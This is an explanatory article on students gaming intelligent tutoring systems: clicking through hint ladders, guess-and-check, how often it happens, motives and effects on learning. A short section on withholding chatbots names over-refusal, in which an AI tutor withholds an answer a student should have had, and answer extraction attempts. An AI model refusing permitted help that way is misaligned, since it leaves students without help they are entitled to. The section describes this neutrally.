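# Help abuse in intelligent tutoring systems and the extraction of withheld answers from AI tutors

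## Background: tutors that hold back the answer

Help abuse is using a teaching program's hints to get an answer without reading or thinking about the explanation. The term comes from research on intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs that follow a student's work on a problem and give feedback and hints on each step. Designers of these systems usually put the answer at the end of a series of hints and hope that most students will need only the first one or two, but some students click straight through to the end. More recently, teachers have begun to offer students chatbots that are instructed to help with a problem but not solve it, and some students try to get the solution from those too.

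### Steps, feedback and hints

*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes a tutoring system as two nested loops. The outer loop chooses a task, such as a physics problem that takes between a few minutes and an hour. The inner loop runs once for each step the student takes towards solving it, such as writing a line of algebra or drawing a vector on a diagram. Simpler teaching programs have only the outer loop, so they set a problem, mark the final answer and move on. A tutoring system is "intelligent" in the technical sense if it has an inner loop. VanLehn thinks the word does some harm because it makes fairly simple behaviour look mysterious.

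Feedback can be just a colour. Andes, a tutor for introductory college physics, turns a correct step green and an incorrect one red. Some systems also diagnose the error. If a student goes from 2 + 3x = 20 to 5x = 20, the software can match the mistake to a stored error type (adding before multiplying) and display a message about the order of operations.

Much of the research on help abuse concerns one family of these programs, the Cognitive Tutors, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University began building in the 1980s. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) reviews the first ten years. Each tutor contains if-then rules that can solve the problems the student is working on. In geometry, for instance, one rule is that if the goal is to prove two triangles congruent, then the first step is to try to prove that their corresponding parts are congruent. The software compares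 each step the student takes with what the rules would produce at that point, a technique the group named model tracing. A second technique, knowledge tracing, estimates the probability that the student has learned each rule and updates the estimate as the student works through the exercises. The tutor keeps setting problems from a section until the estimates for that section are high enough, then moves the student on.

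A Cognitive Tutor can produce a correct next step at any moment, but its designers decided when to show it to the student.

Tutors that hold back the answer usually use a hint sequence, or hint ladder, which is an ordered set of hints for one step, from a general principle down to the answer. VanLehn gives an example from Andes about an elevator that is slowing down as it descends. The first hint draws attention to the slowing. The next states the principle that an object slowing down accelerates in the direction opposite to its velocity. A further hint applies this to the elevator, whose velocity points down and whose acceleration must point up. The last tells the student to draw the acceleration vector straight up. Researchers call this last hint, which states the answer to the step, the bottom-out hint.

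*Hint sequence*, a short reference entry from LearnLab, a learning-science centre in Pittsburgh, describes the hint controls. One button, labelled, for example, "Explain more" or "Next", shows the next hint, and another returns the student to the problem. In the basic design, students can ask for another hint without reading the current one.

Andes gives a hint only when the student clicks for one. Other systems also give unrequested hints, known as proactive help. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, for example, gives one after two incorrect steps in a row.

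### Why designers put the answer last

An early Carnegie Mellon tutor, which taught the programming language LISP, gave answers much more freely. When a student asked for an explanation, it displayed a correct next step and the reasons for it. It did the same unasked if the student seemed to be floundering, which the designers defined as making the same type of error three times or making two errors that the software could not recognise. By 1995 the group had moved to tutors that gave help only on request, starting with a vague hint.

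Anderson and colleagues had a theoretical reason for making students do the work. According to their theory of skill, students can learn a theorem by hearing it, but they learn to use it in proofs only by doing so. They also drew on research that found people remembered material better the more they had helped produce it. Students should therefore learn more from a hint that leaves most of the thinking to them than from one that leaves little.

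This argument is sensible, but it doesn't show that the ladder is the best design, and Anderson and colleagues did not claim that it did. They reported that the vague early hints often annoyed students, who then decided that the help was not worth using. Other students refused to ask for help even when they needed it. This is help avoidance, the counterpart of help abuse, and making answers harder to reach risks encouraging it. When VanLehn surveyed the field a decade later, almost all designers used hint sequences, and there was still little research on the alternatives.

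Anderson and colleagues included the answer in the bottom-out hint for students who work alone at their own pace. If the hints stopped at a general principle, a student who still could not find the next step would be unable to continue. In a classroom, they thought the hints might reasonably stop short of the answer, because a student who did not understand could ask the teacher. Cody (2021) similarly describes the purpose of the bottom-out hint as keeping students from floundering. VanLehn adds that if the software marks steps right or wrong but offers no hints, students tend to guess repeatedly and then give up.

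Anderson and colleagues compared four versions of the LISP tutor on the same set of exercises. One gave immediate feedback on errors, one flagged errors and left students to deal with them, and one gave feedback on request. Every student who used these three versions arrived at working solutions. The fourth version only checked whether a solution was correct. Students who used it failed to solve a quarter of the exercises, took about three times as long as students with immediate feedback, and scored 43% on the tests afterwards, against 55% to 58% for the other groups. These results suggest that leaving students stuck slows them down and reduces what they learn, and that the timing of feedback mattered little for learning among the groups who could finish the exercises. The experiment did not isolate the bottom-out hint, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from that kind of help.

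Students may also have good reasons to seek the answer. Wood and Wood (1999) argue that a struggling student who seeks help strategically would push a tutor towards explicit hints and answers until able to carry on alone. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, propose that some students who skip the abstract hints are looking for a concrete solution to study, as they might a worked example in a textbook. Such a student presses the same buttons as one who copies the answer and moves on, but then studies the answer.

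Definitions of help abuse differ on whether the test is if the student needed the hint or if the student thinks about the explanation. LearnLab's *Help abuse* applies the term to students who ask for hints they do not really need, and treats clicking rapidly to the last hint as an especially vivid case. VanLehn's definition is also based on need. But a student who badly needs help can still copy the answer without thinking, and this is arguably the case that should worry a teacher most. It counts as help abuse under a definition based on thinking about the explanation, but may not under one based on need.

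### How the behaviour got its names

Students were getting around teaching software well before the behavior had a settled name. Baker's retrospective *Gaming the System* credits the first report to Tait, Hartley and Anderson (1973), who were studying computer-aided instruction by teletype, a terminal that prints its output on paper.

In the mid-1980s the Carnegie Mellon group put a tutor for geometry proofs into a large urban high school. Schofield, Evans-Rhodes and Huber (1989), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, observed its use for roughly 100 hours and interviewed the students. A feature called "system select" essentially presented the solution on demand. A few students remarked that their teacher would disapprove of persistent and unnecessary use of it, although they did not say it would lower their grades. Asked why the software recorded all their work, some supposed that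 the record would show whether they were using system select so much that they would learn nothing. The students thus had a fairly clear idea of what overuse was and why it was bad, without any talk of a formal ban. Overuse was a minor theme in the study, which mainly found that students worked much harder with the tutor than without it.

Anderson and colleagues cite the memory research as their reason for replacing the button that gave the solution outright with a ladder of hints. Overuse of the button may have been another reason. They knew of the problem by 1995, when they discussed what to do about "hint abusers", students who overuse hints and learn little as a result.

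Aleven and Koedinger used the term "hint abuse" in 2000. Others had different names for particular tricks, and some researchers and practitioners called the whole range of them "sleazing". A high-school student had coined that word, which was too rude for most journals. Baker, then starting research on the subject, held a contest to find a better term. Desney Tan, later a researcher at Microsoft, won with "gaming the system".

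*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) defined the new term "gaming the system" as behaviour aimed at getting correct answers and advancing through the curriculum by taking advantage of regularities in the software's feedback and help. Its two main examples are help abuse, in which the student asks for hint after hint until the answer appears, and guess-and-check, in which the student enters answers quickly and systematically (1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, or every checkbox in turn) until the software accepts one. In both cases, the student uses a feature meant for teaching, either the hints or the marking, as a way to finish the problem.

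Baker thinks the change of name helped researchers see separate tricks as instances of one phenomenon and look for it outside tutoring systems, and that it connected them with people who study the same thing elsewhere, such as in schools that game accountability rules or hospitals that game performance targets. Baker is less happy with the title of the 2004 paper, which classed gaming as off-task behaviour, along with chatting and staring into space. The group dropped that view straight afterwards. The category fits badly because a student who is clicking through hints is looking at the screen and working on the problem, if only to get it finished.

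### Gaming and cheating

Baker and colleagues distinguish gaming, which generally takes advantage of loopholes in a system, from cheating, which directly violates its rules. Their example is the SAT, the American college admissions test. It is generally acceptable for test-preparation companies to teach students how to guess better from the way the questions are constructed, but not for students to copy a neighbour's answers.

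Under this distinction, a student who clicks to the bottom of a hint ladder is gaming, because the designers supplied both the button and the answer behind it. The student wastes a chance to learn, which is why Baker and colleagues call gaming an inappropriate use of a learning opportunity. The main loser is usually the student, unlike in an exam, where anyone who succeeds by a trick gains something by distorting the measurement of what they know.

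The line between gaming and cheating is less clear in a classroom. Baker reports that when a teacher tells a student to stop gaming, the student typically starts again as soon as the teacher walks away. The student is then disobeying the teacher as well as exploiting a loophole in the software, and whether this counts as cheating depends on whether one applies the teacher's rules or the software's.

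### Chatbots with orders to withhold

A withholding assistant is a chatbot set up to help with a problem without giving its solution. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to generate a reply to whatever text it receives. Whoever deploys the chatbot writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages, and includes a rule against giving the solution. The motive is close to the one behind the hint ladder, and some direct evidence now supports it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* compared students who had practised using the language model GPT-4 with students who had never had access to it. Those who had used a plain version did 17% worse once they had to work without it, while a version with safeguards largely removed the harm.

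Tutoring systems are designed to include a bottom-out hint, which any student can reach by continuing to click. A student using a withholding assistant must instead write a message, which can say anything. An extraction attempt is a message or series of messages meant to make the assistant disclose the solution, and answer leakage is the disclosure itself. The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which the assistant withholds an answer from a student who should have had it. The bottom-out hint guarded against over-refusal in tutoring systems, but an assistant under an absolute rule has no equivalent safeguard.

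Talking a tutor into giving the answer predates AI tutors. VanLehn, who worked as a volunteer tutor in college, sometimes suspected students of playing dumb to get him to give the solution. But the systematic records, with logs and test scores, come from software in which students clicked on hints or typed in guesses. It is an open question whether those records predict how students probe a tutor that answers in conversation and has instructions not to give the solution.

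## How students get the answer out of a sequence of hints

Help abuse and guess-and-check occur in tutoring systems with different designs. *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) describes students using both in two mathematics tutors. A Cognitive Tutor breaks every problem into steps from the start. ASSISTments, which is modelled on the questions in a Massachusetts state exam, presents the whole problem and breaks it into steps only if the student makes errors or has difficulty. Both tutors flag errors immediately and provide a sequence of hints that ends in the answer.

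### Clicking through the hints

LearnLab's *Clicking through hints* describes the usual pattern. The student clicks "Next" too fast to read the hints and stops at the bottom-out hint. The student typically studies that hint for some time, then closes it and follows its instructions.

An invented example shows what this might look like in a log. A problem gives two angles of a triangle, 40 and 75 degrees, and asks for the third. The software has three hints for the step. One student reads them and another clicks through:

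| | Student who reads | Student who clicks through |
|---|---|---|
| Hint 1: "The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees." | 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Hint 2: "Subtract the two angles you know from 180." | 12 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Hint 3: "Enter 65." | not opened | 4 seconds |
| Working out and typing the answer | 8 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Total | 30 seconds | 7 seconds |

A student who reads the hints works out 180 − 40 − 75 = 65 after the second one and doesn't need the third. Another student can get the same answer by clicking through the hints, without having to subtract anything or even notice that the figure is a triangle.

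The reading times are close to those of real students. *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, reports how long geometry students looked at a hint before asking for another. The average was 8 seconds for students who had used only the standard tutor, and 12 seconds for students who had recently received lessons and automatic feedback on how to use help.

Clicking through the hints also works equally well on every step, because the last hint always gives the answer. A student who has learned the trick on triangles can use it on circles without knowing anything about circles. The benefit to the student depends on the system. ASSISTments takes its problems from fixed sets, so each copied answer brings the student closer to finishing the set. A Cognitive Tutor chooses problems according to its estimate of what the student knows, so a student who relies on copying may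 get more problems of the same kind.

*Learning with an algebra computer tutor*, by Sale and Muldner, reproduces a sequence of hints from the Geometry Cognitive Tutor for finding the radius of a circle. The first hint tells the student to enter the radius, the second asks how to calculate it from the diameter, the third states that the radius is half the diameter, and the fourth gives the value, 46.5. A student can skip the first hint without losing anything, because it only repeats the task. But a student who clicks every half-second spends no longer on the third hint, which is the only one that teaches something.

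The other example, from the physics tutor Andes, has a wider gap between the hint levels. The first hint is to check the trigonometry. The second is a general formula for the component of a vector along an axis, with definitions of two angles that the student must look up in another window. The third is to replace cos(20°) with sin(20°). A student could easily spend a minute working through the formula to understand the mistake, but only has to change three letters to turn the step green.

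In papers from 2000 and 2001 on help use in the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, Aleven and Koedinger found that students spent less than a second on 68% of the hint levels before the final one. Adults read roughly four words a second, so a student cannot read even a short sentence in that time. Some students probably skipped hints they recognised from earlier problems, but that is unlikely to explain most of the quick clicks.

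The 68% is a share of hint levels, not of students or requests for help. A student who skips through four levels to reach the answer adds four quick views to the count, while a student who reads one hint and goes back to work adds one slow view. A few students who often skip to the answer could therefore raise the figure considerably.

Education Week (2011) reported on a three-week trial with 58 students in four urban and suburban high-school classes. Half of the students used the standard tutoring program, and 70% of their clicks on the help button were to go straight through to the final answer. Because this figure is based on requests, it is stronger evidence than the 68% figure that clicking through was the normal way to use hints in these classes, although the trial was small.

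University students also click through hints. *University students' achievement goals and help seeking strategies* identified five patterns of help use in a tutoring system, including one it labelled "Click through Help".

None of these measurements shows what the student does with the answer after reaching it. Suppose a third student clicks to "Enter 65" in one second and then spends 25 seconds working out where the 65 came from. Shih and colleagues have this kind of student in mind, one who uses the last hint as a worked example and learns by explaining it. The log would show two very quick clicks and a long pause. But LearnLab describes a pause at the bottom-out hint as typical of students who click through, and some of that time must go on reading the answer and remembering it long enough to type it in, which takes longer for a long answer. The quick clicks are good evidence that the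 student skipped the explanation, but much weaker evidence that the student did no thinking.

### Guessing until the software accepts an answer

A student who guesses and checks never has to open a hint. How long this takes depends on the number of possible answers and on what the software reveals about a wrong one. Suppose the answer is a whole number from 1 to 38, with each equally likely, and the software reports only right or wrong. A student who enters 1, 2, 3 and so on will need between 1 and 38 guesses, with an average of (1 + 2 + ... + 38) / 38 = 19.5. Trying the numbers in a different order doesn't change the average, as long as the student doesn't repeat any.

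If the software also reports whether a wrong answer is too high or too low, the student can halve the range each time and needs at most six guesses, or 4.5 on average. If the answer is 23, for example, the student tries 19, which is too low, and now knows that the answer lies between 20 and 38. The next two guesses, 29 and 24, are too high, which leaves 20 to 23. The student then tries 21 and 22, both too low, and enters 23 on the sixth attempt. Six guesses are always enough because the 38 possible answers shrink to at most 19 after the first guess, then to 9, 4, 2 and 1.

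At two seconds a guess, blind guessing takes 39 seconds on average, longer than the 30 seconds the careful student in the triangle example spent reading the hints and doing the sum. Repeatedly halving the range takes at most 12 seconds, and clicking through the hints took 7. A student who only wants to finish should therefore prefer hints for most numerical answers, and guess when there are only a few options. A multiple-choice question with four options takes 2.5 guesses on average, or about five seconds.

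Students who don't understand the problem can also do better than guessing blindly. In the triangle example, working upwards from 1 would take 65 entries to reach the third angle. But a student who has noticed that geometry answers usually come from adding or subtracting the numbers in the question might find it in five guesses: 115 (75 + 40), 35 (75 − 40), 140 (180 − 40), 105 (180 − 75) and 65 (180 − 115). This takes some knowledge of school exercises but very little of triangles, and it's hard to say whether it is gaming or a poor attempt at the problem.

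Evidence from actual lessons counts against a rule that software should never reveal whether an answer is too high or too low. Baker's *Closing the Loop* reports that an earlier comparison of lessons from an algebra Cognitive Tutor found several features that predicted more gaming, including a lack of directional feedback, such as "try a larger number", in the hints. Perhaps students who learn that their answer is too small have something to think about, and so are less inclined to guess. The way researchers count gaming may also be part of the explanation. A student who needs five guesses gives far fewer rapid wrong answers than one who needs twenty, so directional feedback could reduce the guessing researchers see without making students less inclined to guess. The lessons also differed in many other ways, and a correlation of this kind can't separate these possibilities.

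Baker and colleagues (2008) mention two other tricks. Some students choose to work on material they have already memorised. Others restart problems in systems that save work only at the end of each problem, presumably to get rid of a bad start. Both tricks depend on a quirk of a particular program. Most of the research concerns clicking through hints and guess-and-check, because nearly all tutoring systems give hints and mark answers.

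### Students who do not ask for hints

Students who keep getting a step wrong often don't ask for help, even though the answer is always a few clicks away. Aleven and Koedinger found that after three errors on the same step, students asked for a hint only 34% of the time. In most of the other cases, they presumably tried the step again.

Ranganathan found the same thing in Andes by analysing what students said as they worked. Students often kept guessing at how to fix an error instead of clicking the hint button. Ranganathan calls this "hint refusal", and it accounted for a surprisingly large part of the time they spent floundering. Help avoidance and guess-and-check can therefore be the same behaviour. A student who makes a fourth attempt without a hint is avoiding help, and is also gaming if the attempts are quick and systematic, but not if the student reworks the problem each time. Some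 of these students may be right not to ask, if they have just spotted a slip in their arithmetic.

Roll and colleagues suggest that students may keep entering wrong answers instead of asking for a hint because of several mistaken beliefs: that they should guess when they don't know an answer, that an error is better than a hint, that asking for hints always lowers their skill level, and that only weak people ask for help. The belief about skill levels has an obvious source in the Cognitive Tutors, which show students estimates of their skills and update them on the screen. Roll and colleagues inferred these beliefs largely from log files, which contain no direct evidence of whether a student feels weak, so the beliefs are best read as guesses about what might produce the pattern of clicks.

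Students can both overuse hints and avoid them, because the figures describe different moments. The 70% covers students who have already clicked on the help button, while the 34% covers students who have made three errors and may or may not click on it. The same student could contribute to both by guessing for as long as there seems to be a chance of success and then clicking through to the answer. Using hints as a last resort in this way is close to what the designers intended for the bottom-out hint, except that the student never uses the hints above it.

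Proactive help after repeated errors gets round avoidance, but it also gives a patient guesser another way of reaching the answer.

### How often it happens

Published figures for the frequency of help abuse and gaming range from 3% to 70%, mostly because studies count different things.

LearnLab cites a 2006 study by Aleven and colleagues that compared students' actions in one unit of the Geometry Cognitive Tutor with a set of rules for good help-seeking. Help abuse made up 36% of all actions, or 14% if a run of rapid hint requests counts as one action. Out of every 100 actions, 64 were not abuse, and merging the runs leaves those unchanged. For abuse to be 14% of the new total, the other 36 must shrink to about ten (ten out of 74). An average episode of abuse was therefore three or four clicks long, about enough to reach the end of a short sequence of hints.

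Roll and colleagues quote a third figure from the same study, 30%, for hint requests that followed one another too quickly for the student to have read anything. This category is narrower than help abuse, so a figure below 36% is expected. For most purposes, the 14% seems the most informative of the three. Skipping to the answer is one decision, and counting it four times because the hint sequence has four levels would be misleading.

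In a 2004 study, Baker and colleagues instead watched students in the classroom. Two observers covered five classes of 12- to 14-year-olds who were using a Cognitive Tutor to learn about scatterplots. They watched each student for 20 seconds at a time, in an order set before the lesson so that they wouldn't be drawn to whoever was doing something interesting. They used peripheral vision while appearing to look at someone else. They recorded gaming only if the student made several rapid wrong entries or help requests within the 20 seconds. By this measure, students spent 3% of their time gaming. That figure includes guess-and-check, whereas the 36% covers help abuse alone, so the gap for help abuse appears to be even wider.

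Much of the gap could come from the difference between counting actions and measuring time. If each of the 36 abusive actions in the example above took one second and each of the other 64 took ten, the abuse would occupy 36 of 676 seconds, or about 5% of the time. These durations are invented, but they show that abuse could make up more than a third of the actions in a log while an observer in the same room saw little of it. The two studies also used different lessons and different students.

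In the same five classes, the observers saw 24% of the students gaming at least once. The share who ever gamed was probably higher, because the observers watched each student only about eight times, for a total of less than three minutes over two class periods. If a student gamed 10% of the time and the observations were independent, the chance of missing it all eight times would be 0.9⁸, or 43%.

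The observers saw a smaller group, 11% of the students, gaming frequently, in more than a tenth of the observations of each student. This figure is also uncertain, because one sighting in eight observations is 12.5%, so a student could pass the threshold by gaming in a single 20-second observation.

Baker and colleagues put the share of students who game at least some of the time at 10% to 40% across the systems studied by 2008. Differences in method must explain part of this range, and the setting matters too. Baker recalls a colleague who could not see why gaming was worth studying, because students in her laboratory stopped when she told them to. Classroom students tend to start again once the teacher has gone, so a laboratory study is likely to find less gaming than occurs in schools.

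Some of the range also reflects real differences between lessons. In the comparison of algebra lessons that Baker describes, lesson features predicted more than half of the variation in gaming, nearly six times as much as any earlier model based on differences between students. One of these features was the proportion of hints in each sequence that referred to abstract principles. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* cites another study in which differences in gaming were more closely associated with the learning environment than with the student population. A figure such as 36% of actions therefore describes one geometry unit and the students who used it, and a unit with clearer hints might have produced a much lower figure.

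## Which students abuse help, why, and what they learn

The 2004 classroom study that put gaming at 3% of students' time also measured what the students learned. Baker and colleagues tested 70 students before and after a two-period unit on scatterplots, and made 563 observations of 20 seconds each while the students worked. They wanted to know whether different ways of wasting time affected learning differently. The time-on-task hypothesis, a long-standing idea in education research, holds that students who waste time learn less because they spend less time on the material. If so, it should make little difference whether they spend the lost time chatting, surfing the web or clicking through hints.

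### The test scores of students who gamed

Each test was a single exercise. The student received a data set with four variables, two of them irrelevant to the question, and had to draw a scatterplot of the other two. The researchers marked each step separately, so a student who chose the wrong variable could still earn marks for a sensible scale. The average score rose from 40% to 71%, which suggests the tutor worked for most students.

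The more a student gamed, the lower the post-test score tended to be. The correlation was -0.38, where 0 means no relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one. Gaming statistically accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation). Prior knowledge of scatterplots (a correlation of 0.32) and general academic achievement (0.36) each accounted for slightly less. When Baker and colleagues adjusted for both, the correlation with gaming weakened only to -0.34.

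Students spent 11% of the time chatting about other things, nearly four times as much as they spent gaming, but the correlation between chatting and post-test scores was only -0.19 and could easily have been due to chance. Staring into space and reading magazines were almost unrelated to the scores. If gaming hurt learning only by using up time, chatting should have hurt it more, so the time-on-task hypothesis can't fully explain the harm from gaming.

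Eight students gamed in more than a tenth of their observations. They also knew very little at the start, and none of them scored above 17% on the pre-test. Comparing them with everyone else would therefore be unfair, so Baker and colleagues also compared them with students who started equally low and whom the observers never saw gaming:

| Group | Students | Pre-test | Post-test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
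| Frequent gamers | 8 | 8% | 44% | 36 points |
| Never seen gaming, pre-test of 17% or less | 24 | 7% | 68% | 61 points |
| All students never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% | 29 points |

The frequent gamers learned something, but they gained 41% less than the students who started at the same level. *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* (Baker, Roll and colleagues, 2005) reports a 38% shortfall after adjusting for pre-test scores.

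The size of this gap is very uncertain because only eight students were frequent gamers. The p-value was 0.10, so if there were no real difference between such groups, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the 24-point gap in post-test scores, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 5 points in the gamers' favour to 53 points against them. The correlation across all 70 students is statistically stronger (p < 0.01), but it also depends heavily on a few people, because the observers saw only 17 students game at all.

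A bigger difficulty is that students may have gamed because they were struggling. A pre-test on which many students score close to zero can't distinguish a student who nearly understands the material from one who doesn't understand it at all, and the second student has more reason to click for the answer.

In the same study, students who talked more about the work, to the teacher or to each other, scored lower on the post-test (a correlation of -0.24), and this relationship also held after adjusting for prior knowledge and general achievement. Students who found the lesson hard probably talked more, which is a likelier explanation than that talking to a teacher about scatterplots made them worse at the subject. If so, the adjustments did not fully remove the effect of finding the lesson hard, and the same could be true of gaming. Students who gamed more also talked more about the work (0.37).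 Baker and colleagues suggest that these students may have been getting answers from people as well as from the software, or that teachers went over to students they saw gaming.

### Harmful and harmless gaming

Some students gamed the system and still did well. When Baker and colleagues later built software to detect gaming, they found two groups of gaming students. Those who engage in harmful gaming do it on the steps they know least, and they learn less. Harmless gaming happens on steps the student already knows, and the researchers describe it as part of a broader pattern in which students save their time and energy for the most challenging material.

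This distinction helps explain how a few minutes of gaming could matter so much. Suppose a lesson has 40 steps and a student can already do 30 of them. The student works through those properly, at 30 seconds each, and clicks through the hints on the other ten, at 7 seconds each. Gaming takes up only 70 seconds of about 16 minutes, or 7% of the time, but the student has skipped all the practice on the steps they couldn't already do. Another student who spends the same 70 seconds chatting still has to do the ten hard steps afterwards.

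The labels are somewhat circular because the researchers trained the detector on test scores as well as classroom observations. Poor learning helped define the "harmful" gamers, so it is unsurprising that they learned less. The more informative finding is that they gamed on the steps they found hardest.

In principle, a Cognitive Tutor should limit the harm from help abuse. It credits a student with a skill only when the student gets a step right on the first try, so a student who clicks for the answer on every unfamiliar step should be unable to move past the lesson.

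Baker and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that, in practice, a patient student can get through a lesson because the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones. Teachers also reported moving students on to the next lesson so that they wouldn't fall too far behind the class.

### Motives

In 2004, Baker and colleagues proposed two explanations for why some students gamed the tutor while others who knew just as little did not. One was learned helplessness, in which a student who fails early blames a general lack of ability and starts to avoid anything difficult. The other was that gaming students had performance goals, meaning they cared more about finishing problems or looking competent than about learning.

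These explanations predict somewhat different behaviour. A helpless student should game mainly on the hard steps. A student with performance goals might learn less even on the steps done honestly, because they aim throughout to finish the problem. The finding that harmful gamers concentrate on the hardest steps fits helplessness better, but it also fits the simpler idea that people look for a way round a step when they are stuck, whatever they believe about their ability.

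By 2008 the group had 13 hypotheses, which they tested with questionnaires. The students came from two Cognitive Tutor studies, with 102 and 108 participants, and one study of 323 students who had used ASSISTments. Software estimated how often each student gamed, and Baker and colleagues looked for correlations with the answers. In this selection, a positive figure means that students who gave the answer described gamed more:

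| What the student reported | System | Correlation with gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Being good at maths | ASSISTments | -0.26 |
| Finishing whatever they begin | Cognitive Tutor | -0.26 |
| Finding many items frustratingly hard | ASSISTments | 0.23 |
| Liking maths class | ASSISTments | -0.21 |
| Liking computers | Cognitive Tutor | -0.20 |
| Believing that hard work brings success in maths | ASSISTments | -0.12 |
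| Aiming to get through as many items as possible | ASSISTments | 0.10 |
| Fearing that they will do poorly on a new problem | Cognitive Tutor | -0.04 |
| Preferring problems they will do well on to ones they will learn from | Cognitive Tutor | -0.03 |

The last three correlations are not statistically significant. Researchers had favoured performance goals as the explanation for gaming, but the surveys gave almost no support for this. Of seven relevant questions across two studies, only the one about getting through as many items as possible came close to significance. Anxiety had no more support as an explanation. Baker and colleagues concluded that gaming was most clearly associated with dislike of the subject, frustration, and a lack of what they called self-drive, the tendency to keep working at something uninteresting.

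Even the largest of these correlations, 0.26, accounts for only 7% of the variation in gaming. The case for dislike of mathematics as an explanation is also weaker than it looks, because its strongest support is the question about being good at maths, and a student can like a subject and be bad at it. The 2004 study found that students who knew less gamed more, so some of the apparent dislike may just be low skill. The question about frustration has the same problem, because it was specifically about items being too hard.

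It is also unclear whether the students' attitudes or their gaming came first. The ASSISTments students filled in their survey at the end of the year, after the gaming. Someone who had clicked through hints all year might well find the later problems frustratingly hard. The Cognitive Tutor students answered before the unit began, so gaming in that unit can't have shaped their answers, although gaming in earlier units could have.

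In 2004 the group was fairly confident that lack of interest was not the reason for gaming, but that conclusion now looks premature. The group expected bored students to chat more, and found that frequent gamers spent 15% of their time on other off-task behaviour, compared with 14% for students who never gamed. However, a student who dislikes maths but wants to avoid trouble or finish the problem set has a better reason to game than to chat.

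Teachers were partly right about why students game. Of 18 who had used ASSISTments with their classes, 12 put frustration among their top three reasons, 11 chose lack of self-drive and 9 chose performance goals. Only four chose dislike of maths, and five ruled it out. None thought that students gamed because they disliked the software or found it unhelpful, but they may have been reluctant to say so because one of its creators, whom they knew personally, was running the survey. Among the quarter of students who gamed most, almost all complained of something frustrating about the system, such as difficult problems, poor wording or too much to read.

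Goals may still matter for some kinds of help abuse. *University students' achievement goals and help seeking strategies*, which identified the "Click through Help" pattern, also examined students' goals, separating the wish to do well from the wish to avoid doing badly. Students who wanted to avoid doing badly were more likely to use a strategy labelled "Direct Solution". Those who clicked through the hints tended to worry instead about failing to learn as much as they could. That motive makes sense for a student who wants to see the solution and learn from it.

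### The student or the lesson

If gaming is a habit of particular students, a teacher could identify them once and monitor them, but if it depends on the lesson, the same students will game in one unit and work properly in the next.

In 2007, Baker compared how well the lesson and the student predict gaming. *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces*, by Baker, Corbett and colleagues, reports that in a middle-school tutor, differences among 35 lessons accounted for 55% of the variation in gaming, while differences among 240 students accounted for 16%. In an algebra tutor, the lesson and the student each accounted for 18%. Baker still judged the lesson the better predictor there, because 21 lessons had done as well as 58 students, and a model with more categories can fit the data better by chance. That argument is reasonable, but the lesson's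 advantage was much smaller in algebra than in the middle-school data.

In *An analysis of students' gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system*, Muldner, Burleson and colleagues (2011) came to the opposite conclusion. They used logs from six college physics classes that did homework and test preparation in Andes, and found that the student was a better predictor of gaming than the problem. This surprised them enough that they repeated the analysis on high-school data from the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, where they got the same result.

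Part of the disagreement may come from the software. Andes problems share one interface, so they may differ less in how tempting they are to game. In a middle-school course whose lessons have different screens and kinds of task, the lesson can have more effect on how much students game. College students doing homework also choose when to work and when to stop, which could bring out personal habits that a supervised class period hides.

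This doesn't explain the algebra results, however. Nor does the fact that Muldner and colleagues looked at problems and Baker at lessons explain much. Each problem belongs to a lesson, so knowing the problem should predict gaming at least as well as knowing the lesson. The two groups also measured gaming differently, and it is hard to say which result is the better guide. *An analysis of gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system* (2010), an earlier paper on Andes, found that individual differences also affected where and how students gamed. Gaming may therefore depend on how the student and the lesson interact. For example, some students may game whenever the hints are poor, and others only when they are behind.

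To find out why students gamed some lessons more than others, Baker and colleagues listed 79 ways in which Cognitive Tutor lessons can differ. The list came from a team of six that included three designers of the tutors and a mathematics teacher who had used them in class. It includes the reading level of the hints, the number of steps in a problem, whether the toolbar icons make sense, and whether the problems involve fantasies such as being a rock star. The researchers then coded about 20 algebra lessons for these features and estimated the amount of gaming from 1.2 million student actions. The main results appeared in 2009.

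They first grouped the 79 features into six factors, sets of features that tended to occur together. One factor accounted for 29% of the variation in gaming between lessons. It included the abstract hints and missing directional feedback already mentioned, as well as unclear icons, hints that did not improve later performance, and problems that used the same number for two different quantities. Most of these would make a lesson harder to follow. The factor also included a lack of text unrelated to the task, such as background detail added to make a problem more interesting.

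Two other features improved the prediction. Students gamed more when it was unclear where to begin the first problem, and less in lessons on solving equations, even though those lessons have no background text. Together with the factor, these features accounted for just over half of the variation in gaming.

The general claim that students game more when a lesson is confusing is plausible and agrees with the survey results on frustration. The links between individual features and gaming are less certain. With 79 features tested, about four should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none is related to gaming, and only three did.

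Students gamed somewhat more in lessons where more of the hint sequences ended by telling them what to do. This feature accounted for 14% of the variation in gaming, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Giving the answer at the end may well encourage gaming, but in these lessons it was at most one influence among several.

### Learning from the answer

Some students may learn from clicking through to the answer, which the discussion so far has treated as a loss. Shih and colleagues tested the idea that some students use the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, as a worked example, and that the benefit depends on how long they think about it. Research on worked examples gives good reason to expect this, since students who explain a finished solution to themselves often learn from it.

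The difficulty is that a log records clicks and keystrokes, not thinking. A student may think about the hint before typing the answer, or type it first and then wonder why it was right. In the second case, the log adds the wondering to the time for the next step. Shih and colleagues therefore estimated the two parts separately and added them:

Thinking time = (time from hint to answer − typing time) + (time on the next step − usual time on a next step)

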